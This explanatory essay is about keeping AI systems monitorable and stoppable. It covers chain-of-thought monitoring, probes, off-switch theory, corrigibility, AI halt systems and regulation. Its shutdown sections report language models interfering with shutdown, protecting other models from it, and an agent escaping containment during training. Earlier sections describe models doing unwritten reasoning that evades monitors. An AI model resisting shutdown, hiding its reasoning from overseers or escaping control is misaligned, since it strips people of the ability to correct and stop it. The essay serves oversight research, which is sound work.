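In a transformer, there are *L* layers between one written token and the next. Each layer may have to combine information from all *T* tokens and all *D* numbers, which takes log *T* and log *D* steps when done in pairs. A recurrent network also carries an internal state from each token to the next. It may write text too, but information can bypass the text through this state, so the longest path can run through all *T* tokens.

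Take a model with 60 layers, 100,000 tokens and 8,000 numbers per token. Using base-2 logarithms, log *T* is about 16.6 and log *D* about 13:

*transformer: 60 × (16.6 + 13) ≈ 1,800*

*recurrent network: (60 + 100,000) × 13 ≈ 1.3 million*

The recurrent network could do about 700 times as much hidden consecutive work as the transformer. Doubling the length of the text would add 60 steps for the transformer and another 1.3 million for the recurrent network.

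Some designs allow even more. In one proposal, a transformer feeds its internal state back into the first layer instead of writing a token. If people can't read that state, 10,000 such steps would bring the example to about 18 million. *L*, *T* and *D* set no limit for a model that keeps a lasting memory in a form people can't read, because it can add to its earlier unread work each time someone uses it. Google DeepMind's report on paradigm shifts treats near-unlimited memory as an ordinary evolution of current models, so such a model could appear without anyone announcing a new paradigm.

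These figures are upper limits, and some are much too high. For example, Mamba is a recurrent design, but a computer can combine its state updates in parallel, so its true depth is far lower than the general formula gives. A model may also leave most of its available depth unused. The figures depend on someone's judgment about which states people can read, and that judgment can change them enormously.

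### DiffusionGemma

Most language models write from left to right, but Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. After each revision, it passes on the current draft and, for each position, a set of numbers that blends the tokens it considers likely. People can read the draft, but the blends seem unreadable at first.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, compared it with the Gemma 4 model on which it is based:

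| Model and assumption | Upper limit on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read only finished blocks | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can also read the states between revisions | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

The figure of 28.6 applies if DiffusionGemma makes all 48 revisions. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

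To find out whether people could read the blends, the researchers first kept only the tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3%. The model's scores on coding, maths and science tests didn't fall, so a short list of words and word pieces can apparently contain what the model needs from the blends.

The researchers then used 800 prompts from real users to check what those tokens were. Most were guesses at the final text: the token that ended up in that position, one that ended up nearby, or one with a similar meaning. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% fell into one of these groups. The researchers couldn't classify the rest, which, though small, could still matter if it contained the part of the reasoning an overseer needed.

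They also ran published tests of monitorability. In some, researchers change the prompt in a way that affects the model's behaviour, and a monitor has to work out from the response whether they did. In others, a problem has only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to find evidence of which one the model used. The monitor read only the finished text and did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually makes a model harder to monitor, so the comparison may have been slightly unfair to it.

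The only public test of whether monitoring catches misbehaviour gave no evidence, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it. The responses also spanned many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, much as an ordinary model writes its tokens, so monitoring might work less well when all the reasoning fits inside one block.

A reader of the finished text can miss how DiffusionGemma reached its answer. When it was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasoning, it first wrote 9. It then filled in the reasoning further down and went back to change the answer to 8. In the finished text, the reasoning looks like a justification added afterwards, although the model had used it to correct the answer.

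In another example, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it. The calculation needed the 3, but an overseer could have seen it only in the intermediate drafts. Saving and checking those drafts at every revision would require more resources.

The model's reasoning remained fairly readable after this change of architecture, but partly because of how DiffusionGemma is designed. It builds its blends from its representations of ordinary tokens, which keeps them close to words. Engels and colleagues warn that larger blocks, or heavy training on results alone, could make the intermediate states much harder to read. They also say that their case for treating these states as readable "is not airtight".

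### Probes inside the model

Overseers can also examine a model's internal activity. A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers fit to the numbers inside a model to detect something specific, such as whether the model is about to make a mistake. Using a probe doesn't require the model to write anything, so it might be an alternative to monitoring the chain of thought.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested whether this works equally well on different transformers. He used probes to detect when a model was predicting the next token badly. The model's confidence already gives some warning of this, so he measured only what the probes added. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and the overall strength of the model's internal activity removed about 60% of the apparent signal. A company that skipped this step could easily think its probe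 was much better than it was.

His best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on nearly the same data in nearly the same way. On a scale where 0 means the probe added nothing and 1 is perfect, three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw on earlier text) scored about 0.10. The six others scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.25, while those with 410 million and 1.4 billion both scored about 0.11.

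The signal was present early in training, when the models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters both scored about 0.3. Both scores later dropped, and only the smaller model's recovered, even though the larger one ended up better at predicting text. Ordinary performance tests would not have shown that the larger model's probe had stopped working.

The paper's title is too strong, though. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and values per token, yet Mistral scored 0.31 and Llama 0.09, so training evidently matters too. Even within Pythia, the three models that lost the signal share both a layer count and a head count that none of the others have, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

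The practical benefit was also small. When Carmichael's probe and a confidence check each flagged 20% of GPT-2's tokens, the probe alone caught 14.9% of all errors. Replacing the probe with random flagging would have caught 13.0%. Probes on Llama models that had lost the signal still caught about 12%, not much less than probes on some models that had kept it. On convincing falsehoods, the probes did little better than chance. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved deception, so a probe for deception might behave quite differently.

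The study gives a safety team good reason to retest each probe on every new model, even if the new model is still a transformer. If a probe finds nothing, the model may be fine, or training may have erased the signal the probe relied on.

### Reasoning that models no longer need to write

A monitor that reads the chain of thought can fail if the model deliberately shapes what it writes or doesn't need to write much.

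In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can deliberately shape their reasoning text was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models by giving them problems along with instructions about their reasoning text, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, depending on the model. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

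A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase when told to probably can't easily disguise a plan either. But overseers worry about a model with its own reasons to hide something, and following a user's instruction is only a proxy for that. OpenAI also said it didn't know why the scores were so low, or whether they would stay low.

The outlook had worsened by November, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this kind of control. In the March study, reinforcement learning on maths had instead cut one small open model's control score by more than a factor of ten. The effect seems to depend on the training, so a developer can't assume either result applies to its next model.

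In the same November study, OpenAI measured how much models can do without a chain of thought. Some architecture changes improved this ability, and so did making the underlying model better at predicting text. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though it calls its two measures imperfect.

Opaque serial depth limits how much a model can work out in one pass, but a model trained to predict better can do more within the same limit. Chain-of-thought monitoring could therefore gradually stop working without a new architecture, even if Google DeepMind is right to assume that the current paradigm will continue.

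OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew public attention to the issue. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the pseudonymous draganover (2026), cites a press report that Astra is a *looped transformer*, which runs its numbers through some of its layers several times before writing a token. Running all 60 layers of the earlier example four times would raise its depth from about 1,800 to about 7,100.

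The chief scientist replied that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is far shallower than the recurrent network in the example. But a model can become harder to monitor without a large change in depth, and OpenAI has reported that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside testing supports the same conclusion. When the UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, it tracks the properties that make them monitorable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

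Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its final output. The reward doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids teaching the model to get favorable verdicts. Monitorability improved in all three models whose chains of thought the researchers had deliberately made less useful. The method may not reveal reasoning that a model no longer needs to write, because a chain of thought can predict the answer very well without showing how the model reached it.

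### What companies could disclose

Outsiders had to argue about Astra from press reports and a single comparison with GPT-4. Five days after Constantin's article, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what AI companies should make public instead:

- **Architecture:** how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow, with opaque serial depth as the suggested measure, and whether agents can communicate in a form people can't read.
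- **Evidence:** what they know about how monitorable their models are, with outside experts who see the full results and run experiments of their own, perhaps every six months.
- **Policy:** which designs they consider risky, what tests would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how they weigh monitorability against performance.

The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company doesn't plan to release. Covering prototypes is sensible because a company can drop a design more cheaply before it has built products on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran mostly on an unreleased prototype.

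Companies will worry that reporting depth gives away trade secrets. Redwood Research suggests that an outside evaluator could check a reported depth without seeing the design, by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false statements. A company could publish its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, since anyone could calculate the latter. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4 took a similar form but had no outside verification.

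The part about communication between agents could matter as much as the part about reasoning. Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents had posted messages in words and left readable chains of thought. If the agents had exchanged internal states instead, the investigators would have had far less evidence. Opaque serial depth is a poor measure of this danger because agents can share a lot of internal information while adding very little depth.

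Companies would also need to agree on which states count as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule to go with Redwood Research's plan. A state counts only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, it is still made of the same tokens, and developers haven't altered the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. Under this rule, DiffusionGemma's blends probably wouldn't count, because each mixes several tokens. DiffusionGemma's reported depth would then be close to 28.6 times Gemma 4's, instead of 1.1 times.

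A company can apply the stricter rule before training a model, when it is still easy to choose another design. But the rule ignores most of what happens in later training. A model's chain of thought could become illegible while its depth by this measure stayed low, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

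Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain completely the mechanisms inside neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

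Lindsey's team wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. One reason Lindsey gives is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also investigates misbehaviour after the fact, when people often want to know what a model was "thinking" as it acted.

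Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into ordinary text looks more tractable. Anthropic already uses such translation tools as a basis for monitors on its live systems. The tools could be especially useful for models that write out little of their reasoning, provided that researchers can build a translator for each design.

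Like the explanations developers add to sepsis models, such a translation is produced by a separate process and can be fluent but wrong. A physician could trust MYCIN's printed rules as an account of what it had done because the program ran nothing else. To trust a translator, researchers have to test it on cases where they already know what the model was doing, and they would need new cases whenever the model changed substantially. Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

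## Does an off switch work on every kind of system?

A monitor that detects a problem is of little use unless someone can then stop the system. For most of AI's history, how well an off switch worked depended on how fast people reacted, whether they had permission to use it, and what happened once the system stopped. Some newer systems can also foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

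On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because nobody stopped its order router in time. The router was a rule-based program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, traces the loss to a mistake a few days earlier, when a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

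That old code no longer detected when it had completed an order. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, the code kept sending orders to the market for each one. In about 45 minutes, this produced 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per customer order.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer order collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the company hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block new orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If those positions had built up at a steady rate, a connected limit would have stopped the router in about a second. Knight already had automatic cut-offs for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build them.

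Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. But their screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

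*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses Knight to challenge Google DeepMind's argument that a misaligned AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Knight's router had no way to hide what it was doing, but access to the market and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the loss. However, the review counts a financial loss as severe only above $1 billion, and Knight lost less than that. The review's other example does meet the threshold. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed.

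Two years before Knight's loss, a futures exchange had shown that an automatic stop can work. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered, in what is now called the flash crash. As the price of a widely traded stock index future collapsed, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in it for five seconds. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by two US regulators, selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price steadied and began to recover soon after trading resumed.

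No person could have assessed the market and ordered a halt that quickly. No one can know how far the price would have fallen without the pause, but the timing suggests that it helped. But the pause covered only that exchange's futures, and many individual shares kept falling. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

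### A safe state and someone with authority

Five seconds without trading does little damage, but a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

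Cruise explained in its recall notice the next month that the software had mistaken the accident for a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after such a collision to get out of traffic. Staying where it was would have been safest for the woman trapped underneath. Even the final stop wasn't safe for her, since the car came to rest on top of her and rescuers had to free her. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so they would stay still after certain crashes.

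Engineers therefore have to decide what a system should do when it stops, and the right answer can depend on facts that the system has got wrong. Likewise, cutting off a hospital agent's access prevents new orders, but an infusion it started an hour ago may keep running, and stopping the infusion as well could harm the patient.

Someone must also have the authority to stop the system and know when to use it. Knight's technology staff could presumably have disconnected the router, but no procedure required them to. Nobody at the hypothetical AI company that Carlucci and colleagues analysed had the authority to pause the coding agent.

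American politicians disagree about who should have the authority to shut down advanced AI. Of two bills Stan describes, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the switch with the company. California's governor has ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and check regularly that it works.

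Some experts doubt that one switch would be enough. Companies spread large models across data centres designed to keep running when one part fails, and they may not control all of those data centres. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can switch off every copy.

### Why a system might resist

Knight's router would have stopped at once if someone had cut its connection. Its rules didn't cover shutdown, so it couldn't take one into account. A system that picks actions by predicting their results may avoid being shut down if its predictions include its own shutdown. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts the reason as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The system can't finish its task once it is off, so it may avoid shutdown even if it has no fear of death or wish to survive.

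*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a system would leave the switch alone. In the game, a robot has the same goal as the person in charge but is uncertain what that goal is. It can immediately take the action it is considering, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and let them decide.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance to it being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes a mistake, they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to them has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is the best option because the person's decision reflects information that the robot lacks.

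This changes if the robot is more confident and the person sometimes gets the decision wrong:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Person's error rate | Act immediately | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

In the last row, the person wrongly blocks a fifth of good actions and wrongly allows a fifth of bad ones. Deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4, less than the 8.5 the robot expects from acting immediately. In general, for a gain *G*, a loss *L*, confidence *p* and error rate *e*:

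*advantage of deferring over acting = (1 − p)(1 − e)L − peG*

The first part is the harm the person prevents, and the second is the benefit lost when the person blocks a good action. With these payoffs, a robot that is 95% confident will defer only if the person errs less than about 9.5% of the time. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment erred far more often than that, often by accepting wrong suggestions.

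The result is reassuring if the robot judges its own uncertainty accurately. But *p* is the robot's own estimate, so a robot that is wrongly certain an action is good will calculate that it should go ahead, even though this is when it most needs someone to stop it. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that a programmer's mistake in the set of goals the robot considers possible can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. More training could also increase a system's confidence faster than its accuracy.

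### The corrigibility problem

An alternative is to make a system accept shutdown whatever it thinks of the person's judgement. AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent stop when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted the agent to keep the button working and to build the same behaviour into any systems it creates.

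One idea researchers have examined is to compensate the agent for what it loses by shutting down. If it expects to earn 100 points by continuing to work and none after a shutdown, the designer adds a bonus of 100 points for shutting down when someone presses the button. The agent then has nothing to gain by preventing the shutdown. If the bonus were 110 points, the agent would try to get someone to press the button.

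An exact bonus makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so it has no reason to repair a broken button or to put one in a program it writes to help with its work. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they studied met all the requirements they set.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the difficulty precise with three theorems. They show that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to get the shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

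Suppose, for example, that a warehouse agent ranks all outcomes consistently and is exactly indifferent between packing 100 boxes today and packing 60 before a shutdown. If a customer orders one more box, the first outcome becomes slightly better, and the agent now has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. It could be made indifferent again, but only until the next order arrives. An agent that cares about small differences in its work will hardly ever be indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

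Thornley also shows that patience makes the problem worse, because a patient agent will give up more to influence the button. An agent that values each day's work at 90% of the day before values an endless run of days at 10 times the first day. For an agent that uses 99% instead, the run is worth 100 times the first day. If each faced a 10% chance of being switched off for good before it started, the first agent would give up the value of its first day's work to remove the risk, and the second would give up ten times as much. Developers want agents that can work towards distant goals, so they are pushing towards more patient agents.

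Thornley suggests giving up on a complete ranking. The agent would prefer better work to worse work over the same length of time but would have no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer one. Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents in simple grid worlds to behave roughly this way. It is much less clear whether the method would work on an agent that runs a business or writes software.

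These mathematical results depend on what a system aims for and believes, not on how it is built. They would apply to a program of hand-written rules that did the calculation in the table above, but not to a system that doesn't choose between outcomes, such as the three-point sepsis alert. A language model is somewhere in between, because it may act as if it had a goal under one prompt and drop the goal under another. People therefore have to test how far the theory describes it.

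### Language models that interfered with shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, ran the best-known shutdown experiments. The researchers gave a model simple maths problems to solve on a computer, then warned it partway through that the computer would shut down before it could finish. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown to keep working.

In those runs, the researchers didn't ask the models to allow the shutdown. When they explicitly told the models to allow it, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs and OpenAI's codex-mini in 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had interfered a few times without the instruction, but complied every time they received it.

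Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which was more important. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority even if the problems remained unfinished, the interference disappeared in the models they tested.

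Palisade then tested many more wordings in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Clearer instructions greatly reduced interference in most models, but some still interfered, and the rate reached 97% in the worst combination of model and wording. Models interfered more when the prompt suggested that they would never run again. They were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules. Confusion about priorities doesn't easily explain that result.

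Two studies from 2026 extended the experiments. In Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance on Robots*, a language model controlled a robot dog and could see a person press its shutdown button. The model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 runs with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter, Crispino and colleagues, found that models sometimes protected other models from shutdown without being asked. This would matter to any company that relies on one model to stop another.

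So unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour, though probably not all of it. The experiments don't show that the models want to survive, because training that rewards finished tasks could also teach a model to get around anything in its way, including a shutdown. That is some comfort, since developers can change the training. But people are most likely to need an off switch when something unexpected has happened, and they can't count on having written clear instructions for that situation in advance.

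The models in the maths experiment could also reach the off switch, because it was on the computer they were using. A company can avoid this by putting the switch somewhere the model can't reach.

### OpenAI's halt system and the September pause

OpenAI already had a plan for stopping its agents quickly when it needed one in September 2026. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced that its most serious alerts would page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. Knight's staff had no rule like this, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

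When an agent got online during training on 20 September, the alert went out about 12 minutes after its first successful contact with the outside chatbot, according to Stan, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this was one of the most serious alerts, the run continued after it for about five times as long as the August rule allowed.

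TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's 11-day pause covered the faulty run and also any use of tools by the company's most capable models. OpenAI abandoned training the model involved and planned a new run with further work on alignment. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced in October that training had resumed.

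Control Room, the central halt system that OpenAI described in November, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, explains that a monitor or a member of staff first marks a job as stopped. Each job has to keep requesting the computing power it needs to produce output, and the system refuses the marked job's next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because earlier permissions are stored temporarily and take time to expire. OpenAI is trying to remove it.

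If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses every request until Control Room is working again, which engineers call *failing closed*. 日本時事新聞 adds that the halt doesn't depend on researchers having built a stop function into their own programs. It doesn't depend on the model's cooperation either, and it would work the same way on a transformer, a recurrent network or a sepsis model running on the same computers. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI accepts that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research.

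The 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay. If the automatic stop had worked at Control Room's speed on 20 September, the agent would have been online for about 13 minutes, nearly all of them before the alert. A faster switch would have made almost no difference if staff had still taken two and a half hours to decide.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the system. At Knight's average rate, the router would have made another 52,000 trades in that time, costing about $6 million. Control Room also stops only a model's output, so a program that an agent has already started on someone else's computer would keep running.

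Failing closed suits research because interrupting a training run loses time and money but usually hurts nobody. The same design could be deadly in a robotaxi on a motorway. Even in research, the expense and delay can affect people's judgement. OpenAI wrote in August that its new precautions had already caused "great cost and delays". The staff who decide whether to halt a run know this, and they may be slow to do it at a company racing its competitors.

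### Architecture or the ability to anticipate

The cases so far suggest that an off switch's reliability depends on whether the system can anticipate its overseer. Knight's router and Cruise's taxi could not, and both would have obeyed a stop command. The language models in Palisade's experiments could read a warning and work out what it meant for their task. The off-switch game implies that a rule-based planner with a model of its own off switch could resist too, so architecture doesn't seem to be the deciding factor.

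A system can also learn to avoid being switched off without anticipating it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and brings it in, so it loses the reward. After enough rainy days, the robot may learn to stay indoors because going outside has earned little reward, even though it has no concept of being overseen.

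Whether the robot learns this depends on its learning method. One standard method, Q-learning, updates the robot's estimates as if it will always take the best action available next, so interruptions don't bias what it learns in the long run, provided it still gets enough chances to explore. Another method, Sarsa, uses the actions the robot really takes, including those the person forces on it, so the robot can learn to avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. So a system's design can determine whether the off switch changes its behaviour, even when the system can't anticipate anything.

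Anticipating a shutdown does no harm by itself. A model that expects one may save its work, as a good employee would. To prevent the shutdown, a system needs a reason to continue and access to the switch. Developers can only partly control the reason, which can come from a goal, a prompt or habits learned in training, but they have much more control over what the system can access.

Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the same task and off switch to several systems, such as a planner with hand-written rules, a small trained agent, and an agent built on a language model. Each system would receive advance notice of the shutdown in half of its runs. If notice made the planner interfere as well, architecture couldn't be the cause. If the trained agent changed its behaviour after repeated shutdowns without notice, anticipation couldn't be the only cause.

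## What happened when regulators applied old rules to new systems

Regulators can't wait for experiments to show which practices carry over. When a company brings them a new kind of system, they have to apply their existing rules, rewrite them or exclude the system from them. Their choices in aviation, medicine, banking and EU law show which requirements depend on how a system is built. However, a rule can stay in force without preventing any harm.

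### Aviation and the missing link to the code

Airliner manufacturers usually follow a standard called DO-178C to show that their software is safe. Engineers write requirements, break them down into more detailed ones, and link each piece of code to the requirement it carries out. For example, one requirement might be that the software warns the pilots if the plane descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. An inspector can trace that requirement to the code that compares the height with 500, and then to the tests of that code. The inspector can also start from the code and look for the requirement it carries out. Knight Capital's router might have failed this check, because one server still held code the company had stopped using nine years earlier.

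For critical software, engineers must also show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing.

Both checks lose most of their value with a neural network. The program that runs the network mainly multiplies and adds, and it looks much the same whatever the network has learned. Engineers can trace that program to a requirement, and they may need only a handful of tests to run all of it. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can identify which weight represents 500 feet. An inspector who approved every line of code would therefore still know almost nothing about when the warning will sound.

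Testing the finished network can't fully make up for this. US and European rules aim to keep failures that would probably destroy an airliner below about one per billion flight hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly:

*3 / n*

Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would require three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take a thousand simulators running day and night more than 340 years. Aviation relies on inspecting the design partly because nobody can test for that long.

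Safety engineering has coped with new technology before, such as composite materials in aircraft and decision-support software in hospitals. But McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), who give these examples in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that the traditional approach needs "visibility of the design" and that engineers are finding it hard to adapt it to AI fast enough. Composite wings may have caused less trouble because engineers can still describe the design, even though the material is new.

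In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguished *learned* AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can assess a frozen network once per version, as a fixed design, but a network that keeps learning would need continuing checks. The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses and build on that experience.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards replacing code tracing. Under its *learning assurance* approach, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data covers them, keep separate data for testing, and check that the trained model still meets its requirements once it is installed. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. In November 2025, EASA proposed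 formal specifications based on this work.

Developers must therefore now trace the data and the training process instead of the behaviour of each part. This can reveal that nobody collected images of a runway in snow, but not what the network will do in a situation nobody thought to list.

### Medicine and the clinician's independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that helps doctors make decisions as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts this software if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information and support a professional's decision. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

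A drug-allergy alert easily meets the last condition because the doctor can see the drug, the recorded allergy and the rule that connects them. A trained model has no such rule, so the FDA could have decided that no trained model qualifies.

It didn't. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance, dated 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of it, shows that the FDA lists machine learning beside expert panels and statistical modelling as possible ways of producing recommendations. Whatever the method, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language:

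- which inputs the software needs and why they are relevant
- how it produces its recommendations, in general terms
- what data the developer used, so that doctors can judge whether it resembles their own patients
- how well the software did in clinical studies
- what is missing or unexpected in the data about the patient being treated

Most of this evidence concerns how the developer built and tested the model, rather than how the model reached a particular recommendation. The FDA also thinks it helps if a doctor can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, which is much easier when the software follows a rule.

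Such a description of Epic's first sepsis model might have made a careful doctor suspicious of the antibiotic orders among its inputs, but favourable study results might then have reassured the doctor.

The exemption probably wouldn't have covered that model anyway, because the FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the independent-review condition. The FDA reasons that doctors are unlikely to have time for the review, and that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly. In one of its examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts can escape enforcement, but if the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA intends to regulate it as a device.

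By this reasoning, even a sepsis alert with three thresholds might not qualify, although a doctor can redo the calculation at the bedside. The FDA has in effect adopted Wiener's argument about speed in its reading of the law, and that part of its reading applies to all three paradigms. According to National Law Review, the FDA used to treat urgency mainly as a sign that software was directing the doctor's decision. The 2026 guidance treats it mainly as an obstacle to independent review, which better fits the evidence about human reviewers.

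Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA's new guidance relies on unchanged statutory conditions, so the agency has adapted an old requirement by reinterpreting it. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may find other ways to meet the requirement.

The condition is weak because it concerns what the software is *intended* to make possible. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can understand the explanation, but a product could qualify even if most doctors accepted its mistakes. Physicians who used CORA could check its sources, but this didn't reliably protect them.

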